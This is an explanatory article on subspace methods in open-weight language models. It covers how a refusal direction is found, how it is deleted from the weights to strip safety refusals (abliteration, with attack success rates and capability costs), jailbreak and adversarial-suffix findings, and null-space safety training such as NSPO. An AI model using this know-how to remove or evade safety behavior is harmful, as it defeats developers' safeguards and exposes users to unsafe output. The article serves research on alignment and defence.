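# Subspace methods for protecting and removing safety behavior in open-weight language models

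## What does it mean to isolate a behavior inside a model?

Subspace methods are techniques for changing one behavior of a language model, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests, while leaving the rest of the model mostly unchanged. A researcher uses linear algebra to look for a few directions, in the numbers the model computes with, that track the behavior. The researcher then either confines a change to those directions or keeps it out of them. Developers use these methods to add safety training without losing capabilities, and to protect safety behavior while someone retrains the model for a new task. Others use the same algebra to remove refusals. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because the original developer can't control who edits them.

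### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when the model runs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 116.8 billion weights for the larger of its two models. As the model turns input into a prediction, it computes activations at each layer. An activation is a vector (a list of numbers) that changes with the input text.

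Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b. Each token starts as a vector from a lookup table, its embedding. Every layer reads the current vector through a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through another matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. In gpt-oss-120b it has 2,880 entries per token. Two parts of each layer write to it: attention, which carries information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work, with some details left out, as

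x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

where Attn also takes in the vectors of earlier tokens. Since layers only add, the stream at any point equals the embedding plus everything the layers have written so far. Information stays in the stream until a later layer writes something that cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and different layers can use different parts of the space without disturbing each other. That makes the stream a natural place to look for a behavior.

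### Fine-tuning, LoRA and the training of refusals

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. If every weight is free to move, the change to each matrix has as many entries as the matrix itself. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft, freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns a small addition to it:

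W = W₀ + BA

Here B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and the number of columns in B caps the rank of the change. The attention matrices in the language model GPT-3 are square, with 12,288 rows, so a rank of 4 means training 98,304 numbers per matrix instead of about 151 million. Hu and colleagues used that rank and changed only two kinds of attention matrix, which cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, a user can add BA into W₀ without slowing the model, and can subtract it later.

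A model fresh from its first round of training has no particular habit of declining requests. Developers teach that afterwards, and the methods vary. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three on models of eight to nine billion weights:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers;
- fine-tuning on chains of reasoning that justify a safety decision;
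- preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

The choice of method changed how the models computed refusal internally, as well as how often they refused. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In each case, refusal is stored in the same weight matrices as the model's other abilities, so there is no separate safety component that a developer could lock.

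### What open weights allow

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose weights the public can download. Anyone can then run, study, change and share them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It can't do any of this to a copy someone has downloaded. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but users can leave them off. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month of gpt-oss-120b, and no one can recall those copies. OpenAI acknowledged at release that determined attackers could fine-tune the gpt-oss models to bypass their refusals, and that it would be unable to revoke access.

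Open weights also make most of the research in this field possible, because outside scientists cannot measure directions in activations that a company keeps on its own servers.

### Directions, subspaces and projections

A direction is a vector r of length 1 in activation space, along which some property varies. The number rᵀx measures how far an activation x extends along r. It is the sum of the products of the matching entries of r and x.

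A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. A rank-4 LoRA update to a weight matrix, for example, can change that matrix's output only within a subspace of at most four dimensions. If the columns of a matrix R are directions at right angles to one another, their subspace contains every vector Rc, where c is any list of coefficients. The subspace's orthogonal complement contains every vector y at right angles to it, so that Rᵀy = 0.

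Projection splits a vector x into a part inside the subspace, RRᵀx, and a part in the orthogonal complement, x − RRᵀx. With a single direction r, these become r(rᵀx) and x − r(rᵀx).

If r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), the component of x along r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, so the part of x along r is 3r = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r because 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × (−2.4) = 0. Here the operation removes one of two dimensions. In a stream with 2,880 dimensions it leaves 2,879 unchanged, so people expect it to have few side effects. But it also removes the part of any other information that the model encodes along r.

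The null space of a matrix M is the set of inputs that M sends to zero, the vectors v with Mv = 0. It matters because a change ΔW to a weight matrix alters the layer's output on x by exactly ΔWx. Suppose an engineer stores a set of activations as the columns of a matrix X and wants the layer to treat them as before. The condition is ΔWX = 0, since then

(W + ΔW)X = WX

If (5, 0) is the only stored activation, the matrix ΔW with rows (0, 1) and (0, 2) is an allowed change. It sends (5, 0) to (0, 0) but (0, 1) to (1, 2), so the layer can still learn on other inputs. Engineers call this confining the change to the null space of the stored activations, which means each row of ΔW must be at right angles to all of them. Null-space training, one family of safety methods, relies on this identity.

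People find these spaces with singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix M as a rotation, a stretch along fixed axes, and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection), so that M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the output directions they map to, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ give the amount of stretch for each pair. The input directions that M stretches by zero span its null space. For the matrix X of stored activations, the columns of U with large singular values span the subspace that those activations mostly occupy. Real activations usually spread at least a little into every dimension, so an engineer has to pick a cutoff and treat directions with singular values below it as empty. The protection is therefore approximate, and its quality depends on the cutoff and on which activations X contains.

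### Estimating a direction: formal and casual writing

The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, applied it to formality, with pairs of sentences such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". The model processes both sentences, and the researcher records an activation for each. Averaging the formal activations, averaging the casual ones and subtracting gives

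v = mean(h_formal) − mean(h_casual), and r = v / ‖v‖

where dividing by the length ‖v‖ makes r a unit vector. Each pair shares a topic, so the topic largely cancels and the register remains. The refusal direction comes from the same calculation, with harmful and harmless requests in place of formal and casual sentences.

Zeng and colleagues tested the direction with activation steering, which adds a multiple of it to the stream while the model writes: h′ = h + αr, where α sets the strength and sign. The further they steered toward the casual end, the more colloquial the model's e-mails became. Their model also generates images, and there the same direction changed people's clothing and the style of rooms, although the sentence pairs had defined only the linguistic side of formality. So a direction can affect more than the researcher put into the examples. In their tests on other concepts,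 steering also reduced the text's fluency to about three quarters of its normal level at the strength that worked best.

*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) tested whether any large push to a model's activations would make the text sloppier and lead a judge to mark it as casual. Its informality direction came from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into many separate features) rather than a difference in means, but the same question applies to both methods. Steering along that direction lowered the formality score of English text from 0.615 to 0.165, while random directions of the same kind lowered it to between 0.419 and 0.435.

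One could also train a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, to separate the two groups and use its direction, but *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that, for true and false statements, the difference in means classified about as accurately and had more causal influence on the model's outputs. If a second feature overlaps with the one of interest, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference. This improves classification but moves the direction away from that of the feature itself.

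### From a run-time edit to a permanent one

Steering and projection, as described so far, are run-time edits. Extra code changes the activations on every pass, and removing that code returns the model to normal. For projection, there is another way to get the same effect.

Let W be a matrix that writes to the stream. It takes an internal vector z and adds Wz. Deleting the component along r from that contribution gives

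Wz − r(rᵀWz) = (W − rrᵀW)z

The bracket on the right is a new matrix, W′ = W − rrᵀW. It does not contain z, so someone can compute it once and save it in place of W. For example, let W have rows (2, 1) and (1, −2), and let z = (2, 1). Then Wz = (5, 0), the vector from the earlier example. With r = (0.6, 0.8), W′ has rows (0.8, 1.6) and (−0.6, −1.2), and W′z = (3.2, −2.4), the same remainder that projection left before. Any other z would also give an output with no component along r.

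The argument extends to the whole model because the stream is a sum. If no term has a component along r, the total has none either. Arditi and colleagues show that editing everything that writes to the stream, including the embeddings, is equivalent to projecting r out of the activations at every layer. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that steering by a fixed offset αr cannot be absorbed into the matrix this way, because the offset does not depend on z.

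The edit is permanent in the sense that every copy of the model includes it. It needs no extra code and does not slow the model down. A recipient cannot work out the deleted part, rᵀW, from W′ alone, whereas someone who has both factors of a LoRA change can subtract it.

A weight edit can survive fine-tuning even when the behavior it produced does not. Glass and colleagues made five models give shorter answers by amplifying a brevity direction in the weights, using W + a·rrᵀW with a small factor a. The average answer fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. After fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, three models kept their short answers, one drifted most of the way back to its old length, and one returned to it fully. Across all their experiments, which also covered refusal, fine-tuning undid less than 1% of the weight edit itself. Where the original behavior returned, fine-tuning had restored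 it by some means other than undoing the edit. The presence of an edit in the weights is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave.

Outside the special case of projection, the two kinds of edit match only approximately. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared small weight changes and small activation changes inside an MLP and found that, to first order, they have nearly the same effect if the activation change comes after the MLP. However, a weight change can rescale what the MLP computes without changing the vector that bypasses it, while an activation change applied after the two are combined must act on both together.

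### The linear assumption

All of these methods assume that the behavior varies along one direction or a few. Researchers call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that models represent all features this way, from a weak one, that they represent some this way. The strong version is false, because the open-weight models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. Many studies support the weak version, including work on sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, but it claims so little that hardly any result could count against it.

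Lee and colleagues argue that the claim can be tested only once someone specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. Small changes in how the feature is defined can change the result. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when they instead identified whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Whether refusal is linear also has to be tested in each model, because a positive result in one does not establish it in another.

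A linear classifier can fit well by reading information that plays no part in the model's answer, so researchers test whether the model uses a direction by intervening on the activation and watching the output. But an edit can reliably control a behavior without reproducing the way the model normally produces it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026), steering vectors changed the answers of a Qwen and a Llama model, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change that occurs when the model does the task naturally. At natural size, steering had almost no effect.

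## How was refusal traced to a direction, and how well does the finding hold?

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. In each model, they found a single refusal direction that they could delete to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, or add to make it refuse harmless ones. Later studies confirmed much of this. They also found other directions with similar effects, and a separate representation of harmfulness.

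### Two causal tests

The team calculated the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at each layer and at several token positions. They kept the vector that best controlled refusal on a validation set with little effect on other behavior, then tested it on new requests.

In the deletion test, the researchers projected the direction out of the residual stream throughout each model and gave the models 100 harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. The modified models rarely refused, and a separate safety classifier judged many of their answers unsafe. The researchers needed the classifier because a count of phrases such as "I'm sorry" would also fall if the models had started to write nonsense.

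In the addition test, adding the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests made them start refusing these too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga, responding that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Neither test would be convincing alone. Deletion shows that the model needs the direction to refuse, but refusal also depends on many things that have no special connection with it, such as the ability to understand the request. Addition shows that the direction is enough to produce a refusal when nothing in the request calls for one. However, adding a vector at high strength can trigger a behavior through a mechanism the model does not normally use, as Shih and colleagues found for other steering vectors. If a direction passes both tests, the model's refusals depend on it and adding it can produce them, which is what Arditi and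 colleagues mean when they write that it mediates refusal.

The researchers also found some evidence that the component along the refusal direction varies with refusal in an unedited model. They used an adversarial suffix, a nonsense string that makes a model answer a harmful request when appended to it. In Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests had a large component along the refusal direction, and it stayed large when the researchers appended random text. When they appended the adversarial suffix instead, it fell to about the level of harmless requests. This analysis covered only one model and one suffix.

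Making the deletion permanent in the weights produced different results across model families. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the attack success rate was 78–84% for three Qwen models but only 4–23% for three Llama 2 models. Most of that gap came from the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. Without it, the rates were 61–80% for Llama 2 and 75–79% for Qwen. The Llama 2 system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its content did not fully explain the difference. The two families may also respond differently to system prompts in general.

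### Effects on capabilities

Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on ordinary benchmarks, because an edit that stopped refusals by damaging the whole model would reveal little about refusal. The benchmarks included MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). The table gives scores before and after the edit for the largest model in each family.

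| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

MMLU scores changed by at most 1.4 points, and GSM8K scores rose about as often as they fell. TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark includes questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to topics a model might refuse to discuss.

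Part of the loss seems to come from how they estimated the direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests. Deleting their directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average than deleting the difference in means. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with their method and to 52.8 with the difference in means. A difference in means picks up anything else that separates the two groups of requests, so deleting it can remove more than refusal.

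### Refusal or harm?

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They chose the direction using rules of thumb, considered all their measures of coherence flawed in some way, and warned that the result might not hold in larger or later models. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the newer ones were not uniformly harder to edit. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledged that they did not know what the direction means. They named it for its effect, and it could equally represent "harm" or "danger".

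Deleting the direction and adding it cannot show whether it represents refusal or harm. Suppose a model first classifies a request as harmful or harmless, then refuses the harmful ones. Deleting the harm signal would stop the refusals and adding it would cause them, so a direction for harm would pass both tests. The yoga answer fits this reading, since it cited danger as the reason.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake and harmful ones that it answers. They compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last of the formatting tokens that chat software adds before the model's reply. Activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the last formatting token.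 Wrongly refused harmless requests were close to other harmless requests at the first position but closer to refused harmful ones at the second. Harmful requests that the model answered were close to other harmful requests at the first position but closer to answered harmless ones at the second.

A difference in means at the end of the request then gave a harmfulness direction. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar value, 0.16, for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

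Adding the harmfulness direction also makes a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two directions would have different effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now took the request to be dangerous, while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

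The result for harmfulness is more convincing than the result for refusal. "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal, so a direction that merely promoted refusals should not have produced it. The result for refusal is harder to interpret. In a discussion under an online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that a model which answers "No" has answered the question, not refused it. The researchers replied that the direction mainly promotes words that a model uses to refuse, and that these words depend on the context. Their results support this. When the request was harmful and the normal answer was "Certainly", adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". Because the direction pushes toward "No" in either case, the unchanged answer about the cake is weak evidence that the model's judgment of harm had stayed the same.

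Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, provide further evidence. Some lowered the refusal signal while the model's activations still placed the request among harmful ones, so information about harm can remain in the model when refusal fails. Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector from the activations. It correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks in a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained for the purpose. *HARC* (2026) introduces a fine-tuning method that tries to tie the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that the model acts on information about harm more reliably.

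### How many directions?

Even if the direction found by Arditi and colleagues mainly represents refusal, it might not be the only one. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction passes both tests. Their regions are cones. Given directions b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another, the cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

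A subspace would also allow negative coefficients. Adding −b₁ should make refusal less likely, so the directions in a subspace can't all cause refusal.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They drew 256 random directions from each cone and measured the effect of deleting each one. Deleting the weakest directions had less effect as the number of dimensions grew. These directions failed at the fewest dimensions in the smallest models, perhaps because their residual streams are smaller, with 1,536 entries in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model compared with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

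Deleting one direction from an activation leaves the component along any direction at right angles to it unchanged at that point. The deletion can still change that component in later layers, because they compute their outputs from what earlier layers wrote. Wollschläger and colleagues took the difference-in-means direction and an optimized refusal direction at right angles to it. When they deleted either one, the other became weaker in later layers. Some of the apparently separate directions may therefore be successive steps in one process, and interrupting any step would stop the refusal.

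So they set a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions meet it if deleting one does not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer. They still found several such directions. Deleting any one had a clearly larger effect than deleting a random direction, although the effect shrank with each further direction they found. Deleting several together had a larger effect than deleting one, which suggests separate mechanisms. But they trained every direction toward the same target answers, which they had produced with the original difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that shared targets may limit how distinct the mechanisms can be.

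In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, measured how its activations shifted, and applied singular value decomposition to the shift. The direction with the largest singular value predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions responded to particular features of a prompt, such as role-play or a fictional setting, and some of them strengthened or weakened the main one. In one example, a request for an analysis of how online communities promote divisive ideologies was presented as part of a fictional study. The direction that responded to "divisive" and "ideologies" contributed 0.52 to the main refusal direction at a later layer. The direction that responded to "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical" contributed −0.11, so the fictional framing slightly weakened the refusal signal.

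### Many representations, one control

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, show how refusal can have many dimensions and yet respond to changes along one. They estimated 11 directions from different kinds of refusal in a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model. Some came from requests for help with crime or hate speech, and others from requests that the model should decline for other reasons, such as being incomplete or beyond its abilities. The directions differed considerably. In Gemma, their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

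Adding any of the 11 directions still had much the same effect. The test set was built so that the unmodified model refused half of the requests it should refuse and half of those it should answer. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for requests the model should refuse and at least 93% for those it should answer. The model refuses nearly everything at these strengths, so any differences between the directions would be hard to see, but the trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals was similar at lower strengths too. But the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect in Qwen, and in Llama it raised the two rates only to 65% and 70%.

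The wording differed more. Directions from safety refusals produced answers about harm or illegality, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports something similar in Gemma 2 9B, where two directions about 75° apart belonged to different categories of refusal. Steering along one of them changed the vocabulary of a refusal, but the model still refused. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), the model justified a refusal by its lack of knowledge or by safety, depending on which direction was added.

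The 11 directions differed much more clearly when deleted. Joad and colleagues deleted each one from each of the three models, and in 27 of the 33 cases this removed less than a quarter of the refusals across all categories. Deleting a direction estimated from all the categories together removed 70–87%.

A small example shows how both results can occur in one model. Suppose three entries of an activation record signs of violence, fraud and hate in a request, and later layers refuse if the three add up to more than 3. A harmless request gives (0, 0, 0). Adding 4 to any one entry brings the total to 4, so three directions at right angles all cause a refusal. Mixtures of them with positive coefficients also do, so the directions that cause refusal form a cone.

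Now take a request about fraud, x = (0, 6, 0). Deleting the violence direction changes nothing: the total is still 6, and the model refuses. But let r = (1, 1, 1)/√3, the direction along which the total grows fastest. The part of x along r is (2, 2, 2), and deleting it leaves

(0, 6, 0) − (2, 2, 2) = (−2, 4, −2)

which adds up to 0. The total is always √3 times rᵀx, so it will be 0 for every request once r is gone, and the model will never refuse. Yet the second entry is still the largest, and a later layer could still work out that the request was about fraud. The information about harmful requests occupies three dimensions, while the decision to refuse depends on only one. A difference in means taken over equal numbers of violent, fraudulent and hateful requests would point along r, because averaging combines the three signals.

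Real layers are not linear, so this is only an approximation, but Joad and colleagues found evidence of a shared component. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a small core of features active across many kinds of refusal and a larger number specific to one style or subject. When they rebuilt each direction from its refusal features, the result closely matched the original, with cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97.

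### Refusals that one direction does not control

The tests so far mostly concern refusals that come from safety training, but a model can also refuse because someone has told it to. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They looked for the smallest number of directions that gives reliable control under both addition and deletion, and beyond which more directions add little.

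Deleting a single direction was enough to suppress safety refusals, and different statistical methods found different directions that worked about equally well. Deletion also worked when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, whereas Llama 2's system prompt had preserved many refusals despite deletion.

However, deleting the safety-derived directions did little to stop refusals when the prompt told the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Wang and colleagues then estimated new directions from pairs of refusing and cooperative answers to harmless questions. Deleting up to five of these at once still had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made the text incoherent. The refusal direction is therefore better understood as controlling safety refusals than refusals in general. The researchers tested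 only two fairly small models and don't know what causes the difference.

Reasoning models raise another difficulty, because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind from DeepSeek, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered it away from refusal under different conditions:

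- When they kept the original chain of thought, the model complied with 39–43% of the requests.
- When they removed the chain of thought, it complied with 70%.
- When they let the model write a new chain of thought during steering, it complied with 94%.
- When they supplied that new text but stopped steering, it complied with 48%.

The model's answer depends on its chain of thought, so reasoning that leads toward refusal can partly restore the refusal that steering removed. But when the model could write new reasoning, steering along the single direction was about as effective as in ordinary chat models. In this model, at least, refusal depends on both the direction and the written reasoning, and the direction can influence that reasoning.

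## How do subspace methods protect capabilities while safety is trained in?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at mathematics, coding and following instructions. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, measured a large loss after training Llama 3.1 8B with preference optimization on 10,000 safety examples. Its score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 56.6 to 97.7, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as word limits, fell from 67.3 to 41.2. Subspace methods try to avoid this loss by limiting safety training to changes that have little or no effect on ordinary tasks.

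### Measuring the alignment tax

Sun, Zhang and colleagues define the tax as a difference between two scores:

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

where Φ is the model's result on a set of general benchmarks. The value depends on the model and the training method. The same 10,000 safety examples cost Llama 26 points on IFEval with preference optimization but 10 points with supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimization cost Qwen 2.5 7B only one point. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall when the other rises. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the work of adding a technique to an existing training process as part of the tax, because developers are more likely to adopt methods that are cheap in both respects.

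The tax is harder to measure for a published model, because an otherwise identical version without the safety training usually doesn't exist. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the tax across languages, substitutes copies with the refusal direction deleted. This comparison can miss part of the tax, since a skill that safety training overwrote would be missing from both versions.

Developers could already limit the damage by mixing examples of ordinary tasks into the safety data, or by penalizing the model for drifting from its original outputs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues call these soft constraints, because neither removes the part of a safety update that harms other abilities. In their Llama experiment, mixing in 10,000 general examples brought the IFEval score back up to 64.5, but jailbreak resistance fell to 57.3, almost where it had started.

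### Constraining the update

To protect ordinary tasks, an engineer runs the model on examples of them and stores the activations that enter a weight matrix W as the columns of a matrix K. The null-space identity then applies to a safety update Δ. If ΔK = 0,

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

If every updated matrix meets this condition for its own stored activations, the guarantee holds for the whole model. The first updated layer outputs the same values as before, so the next one receives the inputs its constraint covers, and so on up to the model's output.

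A training step will not normally meet the condition by itself, so the engineer projects it onto the directions that the stored activations leave empty. This takes three steps:

1. Compute KKᵀ. K has one column for each token, often hundreds of thousands of them, while KKᵀ has only as many rows and columns as an activation has entries.
2. Find the eigenvectors of KKᵀ, the directions that this matrix stretches without turning. The amount of stretch is the eigenvalue. For an eigenvector u of length 1, it equals uᵀKKᵀu = ‖Kᵀu‖², which is the sum of the squared components of all the stored activations along u. An eigenvalue of zero therefore means that no stored activation extends along u at all.
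3. Collect the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of a matrix Û, and compute the projector P = ÛÛᵀ.

The engineer then applies ΔP instead of Δ. If the eigenvalues are exactly zero, PK = 0, so ΔPK = 0 whatever Δ was.

For example, let W have rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let (1, 0) be the only stored activation. Let the proposed safety update Δ have rows (0.5, −1) and (0.2, 0.4). Then KKᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Its eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue 0. Only the second goes into Û, so P has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying Δ by P sets its first column to zero and leaves an update with rows (0, −1) and (0, 0.4).

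| Input | Output before | With Δ | With ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), stored | (2, 0) | (2.5, 0.2) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 3.4) | (0, 3.4) |
| (1, 1), not stored | (3, 3) | (2.5, 3.6) | (2, 3.4) |

The projected update does not change the output on the stored input, (1, 0), and has its full effect on (0, 1). It also changes the output on (1, 1), which lies only partly along the protected direction. If (1, 1) came from an ordinary task that the engineer forgot to sample, the constraint would not protect it. Adding (1, 1) to K would protect it, but (1, 0) and (1, 1) together span both dimensions, so the layer could then learn nothing. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to both protect capabilities and train in safety.

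Nothing in the algebra requires Δ to be a safety update, and the same constraint can protect capabilities while someone removes safety behavior.

### From editing facts to training for safety

The constraint came to language models through knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model without retraining it. Researchers in that field treat one matrix in each MLP as a lookup table. An input, or key, might encode "the latest Olympic Games were held in", and the output, or value, encodes the city. MEMIT, an earlier editing method, looks for an update that makes the sum of two errors as small as possible:

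‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ hold those of the facts to preserve. An update that lowers the error on one set of facts can raise the error on the other.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) removed the second term and replaced Δ with ΔP. It took the projection from Adam-NSCL, a 2021 method for training a network on one task after another, and estimated K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. For related subjects that had not been edited, it gave the correct fact the higher probability 67.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% before any editing. AlphaEdit therefore reduced the damage to neighboring facts but did not eliminate it. Fang and colleagues suggested that the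 same projection could improve a model's safety without degrading its other abilities.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed this idea into a training method, NSPO. It builds on a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a safety classifier scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Each step produces a gradient G for every weight matrix, which gives the direction in which to change it. NSPO multiplies this by the projector:

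W ← W − ηGP

where η sets the size of the step. Since each step leaves the layer's outputs on K unchanged, so does any number of steps, and the engineer needs to compute P only once, from the original model.

Niu and colleagues prove that the projection doesn't turn a helpful step into a harmful one. The inner product of G and GP equals ‖GÛ‖², which can't be negative, so a small enough step along GP will not worsen the safety objective. The proof doesn't show how much the step improves that objective. If G lies almost entirely in the protected subspace, GP is close to zero and the model barely learns.

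The team tested NSPO on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using seven safety and seven capability benchmarks. They built K from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code. For safety training they used about 11,000 examples, or 40% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers that people judged for safety and helpfulness. The other methods compared used the whole dataset. The table shows some of the results for Qwen. W-DOOR combines refusal training with unlearning of harmful answers, and BFPO trains on judgments of both safety and helpfulness. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores are attack success rates, so lower is better, while the GSM8K and MATH scores are accuracy in mathematics.

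| Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 74.8 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 57.9 | 37.2 |
| BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 |

W-DOOR made Qwen about as safe as NSPO did but halved its MATH score. BFPO preserved Qwen's math performance but improved safety much less. In Llama, NSPO cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 7.5% to 0.2%, and the largest capability loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions.

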